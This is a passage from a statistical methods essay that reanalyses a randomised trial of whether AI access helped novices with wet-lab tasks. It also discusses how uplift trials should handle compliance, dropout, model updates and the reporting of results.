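| Trimming without monotonicity | People who would attend in either arm | −3 to 45 |
| Corrected for reported AI use | Compliers | 14.3 |

The per-protocol comparison keeps 64 people in each arm; 51 succeeded in the AI arm and 40 in the arm without AI. The one-sided P-value falls from 0.059 to 0.025, so the result becomes statistically significant. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because the estimate rose by only 3.6 points, less than half its standard error. The two analyses also share 128 participants, so the second barely counts as independent confirmation of the first.

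A small change in the data or the choice of test can also move the result across the 0.05 threshold in either direction. One more success in the AI arm would have lowered the P-value for everyone randomised to about 0.04. Analysing the actual 53 and 42 successes with the test Hong and colleagues first registered, a comparison of two proportions based on the normal distribution, would also have given about 0.04. They sensibly replaced that test with Fisher's exact test before unblinding because they expected the low counts to make it unreliable.

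Cell culture was one of four secondary outcomes, and Hong and colleagues didn't correct for multiple tests because each outcome reflects a distinct laboratory skill. With four independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%. A Bonferroni correction would require a P-value below 0.0125, and neither analysis produced one. The tests were also one-sided, as registered, and a two-sided version of the per-protocol test would give a P-value of about 0.05.

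In a separate analysis, the AI arm succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average, with a P-value of 0.02. This adds some information about speed but largely reflects the same successes. It also makes another assumption about missing results, that people who left would have gone on to progress much like those who stayed.

I think AI access probably improved performance on the cell-culture task, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The paper's discussion states the improvement as fact, which is too confident.

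### Equal attendance, different attenders

Attendance was almost the same in both arms, at 83% with AI and 84% without. As in the audit of the 400 programmers, similar rates don't show that the same kinds of people stayed in both arms. AI might keep some struggling novices coming back, while others might stop coming because its advice frustrates them.

The attenders' measured characteristics were similar across arms. Their average scores for prior biology experience, for example, were 4.6 and 4.3 out of 30. That is reassuring, but those scores don't capture persistence, which probably affects both attendance and success. The per-protocol group also included anyone who completed all five tasks early, whatever their attendance. This selects people by their success, although few people can have qualified that way.

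Eleven non-attenders in the AI arm and ten in the control arm failed at cell culture, and the effect under full attendance depends on how many of them would have succeeded. If all ten controls and none of the eleven in the AI arm would have, the effect is at its lower bound of 53/77 − 52/76, or 0.4 percentage points. If all eleven and none of the ten would have, it is at its upper bound of 64/77 − 42/76, or 27.9 points. Allowing for chance widens the range to roughly −12 to 40 points.

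Lee's bounds look far more precise because attendance rates are so close that the method trims less than one person. Without the monotonicity assumption, the range for people who would attend in either arm is −3 to 45 points. The per-protocol figure of 17.2 may well be close to the truth, but near-equal attendance isn't enough to show this.

### AI use by the controls

In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 controls reported using AI, two of them once and two in at most a quarter of sessions. Hong and colleagues found that excluding these four didn't change any conclusion, but it is safer to keep them and divide the effect by the compliance gap. Even counting the four as full users, and everyone in the AI arm as a user, the gap is 94.7 percentage points and the effect on cell culture rises only from 13.6 to 14.3. Two people in the AI arm left within 48 hours without trying the models, and counting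 them as non-users would raise the effect to 14.7.

Seven controls gave no answer. If all seven also used AI, and everyone in the AI arm is again treated as a user, the estimate becomes 15.9 points. Self-reports can also miss a lot, as Sehgal and colleagues found. If 16 controls used AI, four times the number reported, the estimate would be 17.2 points. Contamination on that scale seems unlikely given the laboratory's blocks, but participants also had phones and computers at home.

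The correction also relies on the exclusion restriction, which would fail if disappointed control participants tried less hard. There is little sign that they did, since attendance and self-rated effort and frustration were similar in both groups, though the self-ratings could miss a small difference.

### Baseline differences and subgroups

The AI arm had 15 people with a bachelor's or master's degree, compared with 7 in the control arm, although Hong and colleagues describe the arms as well balanced. The balance test for education gave a P-value of 0.26, but it covers many categories at once and doesn't measure how much having a degree affects success. If graduates' success rate in cell culture was 20 percentage points higher than other participants', the imbalance would account for about 2 of the 13.6 points.

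Adjusting for prior experience of biology and of language models would probably have added little precision, because these self-reported measures hardly predicted success at cell culture. Each additional standard deviation in nonverbal reasoning score, however, nearly doubled the odds of success, so reasoning explained roughly a tenth of the variation in results. If the researchers had measured it before assignment, adjusting for it would have improved precision about as much as recruiting 11% more people. But they gave the test at the end, when only 127 participants took it.

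Subgroup analyses covered only cell culture, because the later tasks had too few successes. They tested whether AI's effect varied with biology experience, language-model experience, nonverbal reasoning or the number of YouTube searches. None of these differences was significant (P-values from 0.12 to 0.90), but the trial was too small for this to be good evidence that the effects were equal. For each standard deviation of extra experience with language models, the odds ratio for AI's effect was multiplied by an estimated 0.57, with an interval from 0.28 to 1.16. This interval includes both a much smaller benefit for experienced users and a slightly larger one.

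YouTube searches are a poor basis for subgroups because participants made them after assignment. The reasoning scores show why comparing significance levels between arms misleads. They significantly predicted success among controls (P = 0.020) but not in the AI arm (P = 0.075), yet the odds ratios were almost the same (1.95 and 1.84), and the direct test of the difference gave P = 0.90.

### Heavy and light users

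People in the AI arm averaged 23 prompts a day, but total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Using more tokens per session or uploading more images did not significantly predict success at cell culture. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between more use and better results.

The data can't support even that much. The estimated odds ratio was 1.39 for each standard deviation of token use, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. The AI arm's success rate was 69%, so the interval is compatible with anything from a fall to 61% to a rise to 86% for one extra standard deviation of use. If people prompted more when their cells kept dying, that could also hide a real benefit of prompting.

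In the AI arm, 40% of participants never uploaded an image. A co-author, writing for METR, notes that image features might help with troubleshooting and that novices may be slow to learn how to use AI well. The trial estimates the effect of access for these users after four hours of training, which may be smaller than the effect for people more skilled at using the models.

### What pooling adds

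After seeing how few people had completed the tasks, Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model to all five, also allowing for differences in participants' skill. For a "typical" task, they estimated a risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without) of 1.42. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and its prior assumptions are right, is 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%.

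For the core sequence, the observed risk ratio was 0.79, but the model's estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The estimated effect changed direction because the model also uses data from tasks on which the AI arm did better. This is reasonable if AI's effects on the tasks are related, but it is harder to defend for DNA assembly. Hong and colleagues found that the AI models often gave participants wrong sequences and materials for that task, which is a specific reason to expect a smaller benefit than on the others.

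The data provide little evidence on whether pooling was right. In cross-validation, which tests how well a model predicts results left out of the fitting, the pooled model scored −309.0. A similar model that treated the tasks separately scored −310.8, only slightly worse. Two models that ignored differences between participants scored −362.7 and −364.9, so the differences in skill clearly matter. All four models gave similar pooled estimates, but their estimates for individual tasks differed. With only five tasks, the trial also provides little information about how much AI's effect varies between tasks.

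Active Site's summary reports success rates of 5% and 7% on the core sequence, then puts the uplift for the average novice between 0.69 and 2.4 times, which matches the pooled model's range. The interval calculated from the success rates alone is much wider, from 0.24 to 2.62, but requires no assumption about the other tasks.

The upper limit of 2.62 for a typical task can't apply to cell culture, because controls already succeeded 55% of the time and a perfect success rate would be only 1.8 times as high. The limit also describes a single task, so it doesn't limit the effect on completing several in a row.

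### Progress through the steps

Counting partial progress is another way to get more information from a trial with few successes. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into steps and found the AI arm ahead at 21 of the 22 steps. These 22 comparisons aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, and the same people attempted several tasks. A model that accounts for the order of the steps gave a less striking but still suggestive result, with the probability that AI helped between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

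Progress measures also depend on how researchers record each step. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined participants' notebooks and chat transcripts for one part of DNA assembly in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Under the original coding, 56 people in the AI arm had chosen the correct materials. Many of them had requested several options, including wrong ones, and only 33 used the right combination in their last attempt. Of those, 29 also used a suitable method, and 12 people completed the task.

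The recoding changes the explanation for the failures. Under the original coding, 12 of the 56 people who got past the choice of materials succeeded (21%), which suggests that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. Under the new coding, 12 of 29 did (41%). The people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so the other 48 wouldn't necessarily have done as well with the right materials and method. The recoding doesn't change the final success rates, and it would change the comparison of progress between arms only if the original coding had favoured one arm.

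DNA assembly also kept most of the AI arm's virus producers from completing the core sequence. Only 4 of the 14 people in the AI arm who produced the virus completed the sequence, compared with 5 of the 9 in the control arm. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes the team found. Better advice might therefore change the result considerably, but reanalysing the 2025 trial can't show by how much.

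### Models added during the trial

The AI arm gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Everyone in the arm got each model at the same time, so the comparison with controls remains fair, though it measures the effect of access to a changing set of models.

The changes affected some tasks more than others. Half of the AI arm had succeeded at cell culture before GPT-5 arrived, so that result mostly reflects the earlier models. RNA measurement opened only at session 23, and GPT-5 was available from about session 28, for roughly 12 of the task's 17 sessions. A larger effect on RNA measurement could therefore have come from the task or from the newer model. With 13 successes across both arms, we would learn almost nothing from splitting the results by date.

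### Nine successes

The trial was designed for much higher success rates. Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core sequence. At those rates, about 75 people per arm would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 of them before the results came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecasts were 12% for controls and 27% with AI, and the virologists among them expected 30% and 40%.

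The control arm had only 5 successes, so the AI arm would have needed 13, more than two and a half times the control rate, for a significant result. The AI arm had 4, and two more would have put it ahead. The results are consistent with both a modest harm and a doubling of the success rate, but they rule out the large effects many people expected, because the interval for the difference ends at 6.9 points, well below the 21.6 points assumed in the design.

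None of the adjustments changes this. Restricting the core-sequence comparison to attenders moves the estimate from −1.4 to −1.6 points, and correcting for reported AI use moves it to −1.5. Pooling gives a positive estimate, but only by using results from other tasks. The trial would have needed about 350 people in each arm to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from the controls' 6.6% with the same one-sided threshold.

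## What design prevents and what to report

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues needed few corrections because the team had prevented most of the problems. Prevention costs money and makes a trial somewhat less realistic, but better compliance alone can help as much as adding hundreds of participants.

### Keeping controls away from AI

Telling people not to use AI often fails. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes four pilots for Anthropic's programming trial. In the first, 35% of the control group used AI. The researchers then made the ban more explicit, but about 25% of the control group in the second pilot still used it. For the last two pilots, with 20 people each, the researchers switched to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recording, and saw no AI use in the control group. The platform and the recording changed together, so either could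 explain the improvement.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* relied on instructions at the start of the experiment and just before the task, and its researchers still suspected 13% of controls of using AI. Hong and colleagues went much further by issuing the laptops and phones that participants used and blocking both chatbots and the AI summaries in search results.

Such measures matter because the effect of assignment is the effect of use multiplied by the compliance gap. Halving the gap halves the effect the trial has to detect, so the trial needs four times as many people. The sample needed is proportional to 1 divided by the square of the gap, as the economist David McKenzie explains in the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*. The last column below applies this rule to the invented trial, for an 80% chance of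 detecting an effect of use of 16.7 points.

| Compliance gap | Sample relative to full compliance | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 1 | about 250 |
| 80 points | 1.6 times | about 390 |
| 60 points | 2.8 times | about 700 |
| 50 points | 4 times | about 1,000 |
| 30 points | 11 times | about 2,800 |

Raising the gap from 60 points to 80 is therefore worth as much as recruiting 78% more people.

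The rule overstates the loss of power if the people who use the treatment are those who gain most from it. In McKenzie's example, the chance of detecting an effect falls from 99.7% to 64.7% when only half the treatment arm takes part, but only to 90.4% if that half consists of exactly the people who gain most. No controls in this example get the treatment. In an AI trial, the controls with most to gain may be the ones who break the ban. The compliers would then have smaller gains, and the rule would understate the loss.

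Researchers can also look for compliers before the lottery. Carter, Delavande and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Screening in Experiments with Partial Compliance*, show that enrolling only compliers leaves the CACE unchanged and makes the estimate more precise. In the invented trial, the 240 compliers alone would give a standard error of about 6.4 points, compared with 8.25 for all 400 people. Carter and colleagues suggest identifying compliers by asking people whether they would use the treatment if offered it, and whether they would use it if not. But people who plan to break a ban may not admit it, and if some compliers answer wrongly, excluding them changes whom the estimate describes. Carter and colleagues therefore recommend asking the questions but enrolling everyone, so that the analyst can check the answers against what people did. They had not yet tried this in an experiment.

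A bonus for solving the task makes participants try harder, as a real user might, but Paskov and colleagues point out that it also gives controls a reason to cheat. Paying participants for attending and following the rules instead avoids that temptation, though they may then care less about succeeding.

### Keeping people and tasks in the trial

Recruiting more participants can't make up for dropout, because worst-case bounds narrow only if a smaller share of participants leaves. If nobody leaves the AI arm, cutting dropout in the control arm from 25% to 5% narrows the gap between the bounds from 25 points to 5.

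The simplest way to reduce dropout is to run a shorter trial, but an afternoon is too short for participants to learn laboratory work or get used to a new tool. Hong and colleagues ran their trial for eight weeks and paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing it. Participants attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. Researchers can also ask at enrolment for permission to contact people who leave, and set aside money to follow up a random sample of them.

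*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), a trial in a university course on mathematical proofs, promised the controls later access to its AI system and took outcomes from course records. It had grades and usage records for 153 of the 155 students who consented. The promise of later access gives controls a reason to stay, but once they get access, the trial no longer has an arm without it. Withholding the study's system doesn't stop students from using another chatbot for homework.

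Making one arm larger is a weaker safeguard. *Better Together* (2025), a hiring experiment with 34,493 applicants, assigned about 70% of them to an AI interview because the researchers expected many to skip it. Only 25% of those invited completed it. The researchers rightly kept the other 19,133 in their assigned arm, because comparing only the 6,403 who completed the interview with all the controls would have been biased, however large the arm.

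Developers in METR's second trial withheld tasks. Researchers can prevent this by giving every developer the same tasks, but the result then depends on how well those tasks represent real work, and developers lose the advantage of knowing their own code.

A trial can instead assign each developer to one arm for several weeks and count every task they do. Developers could still postpone some tasks until the trial ends, and more might refuse to join if they risked weeks without AI. This design is also less precise because differences between developers no longer cancel out. Suppose 50 developers do 16 tasks each, and the logarithm of task time has a standard deviation of 0.8 within developers and 0.4 between them. If AI helps everyone equally, randomising tasks gives a standard error of 0.057, and randomising developers gives 0.126. Reducing the second error to 0.057 would take five times as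 many developers.

### Balancing the arms and fixing the model

Stratified randomisation prevents chance imbalance by randomising separately within each group, such as novices and experts. It has to fix how many people from each group go to each arm, for example by sending two of every four novices to each, because separate coin flips could still come out uneven. Researchers can balance only a few characteristics this way, since four yes-or-no characteristics already make 16 groups, or about seven people per group in a trial of 110. Prevention matters least for imbalance, because adjusting for the same characteristics afterwards works almost as well in all but the smallest trials.

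A mid-trial model update is harder to correct, but researchers can prevent it by using a pinned version, a fixed copy that the provider agrees not to change. Paskov and colleagues note that this depends on the provider's cooperation. The pinned model may also be out of date by the time the results appear. If pinning is impossible, researchers should at least log the model version and date for every prompt and give updates to the whole AI arm at once.

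### What control costs in realism

Hong and colleagues barred participants from using email or messaging apps, posting on forums, or studying the tasks between sessions, all of which a real novice could do. The restrictions probably lowered success in both arms, so it is hard to say whether they made the effect of AI look larger or smaller. Paskov and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which long, realistic studies are more prone to contamination, while short, controlled ones may not reflect how people really use AI.

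How tightly a trial should control AI use depends on the estimand. A safety evaluator usually needs a control arm that doesn't use AI. For an employer whose staff already use chatbots, a trial that blocked chatbots would estimate the wrong effect.

### Fixing the analysis before seeing the arms

Having many possible corrections gives the analyst a lot of freedom. For example, three reasonable definitions of AI use, three sets of covariates, three ways to handle dropout and the option to include or exclude doubtful participants would allow 54 defensible analyses. In the laboratory trial, the significance of the cell-culture result depended on whether the analysis included everyone or only regular attenders.

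A plan limits this freedom if the analyst fixes it before unblinding, the point at which they learn who was in which arm. Hong and colleagues registered their analysis plan and wrote the analysis code before unblinding, though the trial had already begun when they registered the plan. A blinded committee decided who met the attendance rule. After the trial ended, the team lowered the threshold for success at virus production to a fifth of its original value. They didn't know the results by arm at that point, so they couldn't have picked a threshold to favour one arm.

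Blinding the analyst is harder when chat logs exist for only one arm, but a colleague can prepare the data and shuffle the arm labels at random so that the analyst can write and test the code without seeing the real comparison. The plan should also specify what will trigger each correction, such as a difference in dropout above a stated size. An unplanned analysis can still be valuable if the report labels it as unplanned.

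### What to report, and in what order

The following order puts the results that need the fewest assumptions first. The report should mark each analysis as planned or unplanned.

1. *Participant flow.* Give the numbers assigned, started, finished and analysed in each arm, with reasons for every exclusion.
2. *The intention-to-treat effect.* Give it with its interval, unadjusted and then adjusted for the covariates named in the plan.
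3. *The CACE.* State the compliance gap, how the analyst defined and measured use, and how large a direct effect of assignment would overturn the result.
4. *Attrition analyses.* Give the reweighted estimate, then the bounds or tipping point.
5. *Subgroups.* Give the difference between the groups' effects with its interval, and the number of subgroups tested.

Any comparison by actual AI use should come after these. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which includes a randomised study of 101 physicians, reports such a comparison but labels it exploratory and non-causal.

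The most detailed standard for these trials is *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a set of 33 guidelines from May 2026. It makes the intention-to-treat effect the primary analysis and the CACE a sensitivity check. It also requires researchers to register any exclusion rules in advance and report results with and without the exclusions. The significance threshold for a new causal claim is 0.005, though a looser one may be acceptable for direct replications or for registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group.

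Calling the CACE a sensitivity check is slightly misleading. It measures a different effect from the intention-to-treat estimate, so a difference between the two doesn't show that either is fragile. If a safety evaluator mainly wants to know the effect of use, the plan should include that aim and give the CACE equal standing.

The threshold also requires large samples. The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when there is no better benchmark. Even with perfect compliance, a trial needs about 330 to 590 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the 0.005 level. If that is the effect of using the AI and the compliance gap is 60 percentage points, the trial needs roughly 900 to 1,600 people. The median study covered by Paskov and colleagues' interviews had 110 participants.

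Gipiškis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following the 33 guidelines improves research. Although most of the individual rules have long track records in other fields, the full set does not. It is therefore a useful checklist, but weak grounds for rejecting a study that misses a few items.

### The case for description over testing

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argue that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for any uplift study. They ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, with ten employees who had never done laboratory biology. Five had OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. The task was to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three people in the AI arm and one control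 completed all the steps. After a second attempt, the totals were four in the AI arm and three controls. Laboratory tests confirmed the protein for three people in the AI arm and two controls.

They think a test would mean little because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and outcomes are too hard to measure. They would rather record what people do at each stage and which mistakes those people make. They also say regulators and designers don't currently need a single "go/no-go" answer from such studies.

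With five people per arm, no result could meet the 0.005 threshold, because even five successes against none gives a two-sided P-value of 0.008. Observing sessions can reveal problems that a success rate doesn't show. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling people to press red buttons that the equipment didn't have.

They also sensibly advise letting everyone attempt every stage, even after failing an earlier one. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, only people who had succeeded at cell culture could try to produce the virus, so results for that step alone compare people selected by their earlier success.

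But describing results doesn't remove the effects of chance. The confirmed success rates differ by 20 points, with an interval from about −32 to 60. With so few people, a difference in the kinds of mistakes could just as easily come from which people were assigned to each arm. Variation between people is a reason to randomise more of them and to report intervals, which don't require a yes-or-no test. The claim about decisions is also doubtful, because Paskov and colleagues report that decision-makers increasingly rely on uplift studies when deciding whether to deploy a model.

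Romero-Severson and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb for sample size. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the AI arm should have about 100 people. But that 1% describes one attacker's persistence, so it is little help in deciding how many people a study needs. Even if AI enabled a success in 1% of participants, a group of 100 would include at least one such success only 63% of the time. Attributing that success to AI would also require a control arm large enough to show how rare success is without AI.

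### When to repair, bound or rerun

The choice depends on what the reader has to decide. Suppose an employer will buy the AI system if it raises the success rate by at least 5 percentage points.

Analysts can correct the estimate if the data contain what the correction needs. Correcting for dropout requires characteristics measured before random assignment that plausibly explain who left, and some people of every kind who stayed. Correcting for non-compliance requires a reliable measure of use, a compliance gap of perhaps 50 percentage points or more, and no strong reason to think that assignment affected results other than through use. The report should still present the intention-to-treat effect first.

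A trial report should give only bounds if nobody can say why people left, or if reasonable corrections disagree enough to change the decision. In a trial so large that chance hardly matters, bounds of 7.5 and 12.5 points would be enough to answer the employer's question without a best estimate.

A new trial is the only remedy if the bounds fall on both sides of 5 points and it is too late to follow up the people who left. The same is true if the evidence never existed because developers withheld the tasks that mattered, the task measured the wrong skill or almost nobody succeeded. Researchers should fix the cause before rerunning the trial. If the compliance gap rises from 30 points in the first trial to 90 in the second, the second needs only a ninth as many people to estimate the effect of use with the same precision.
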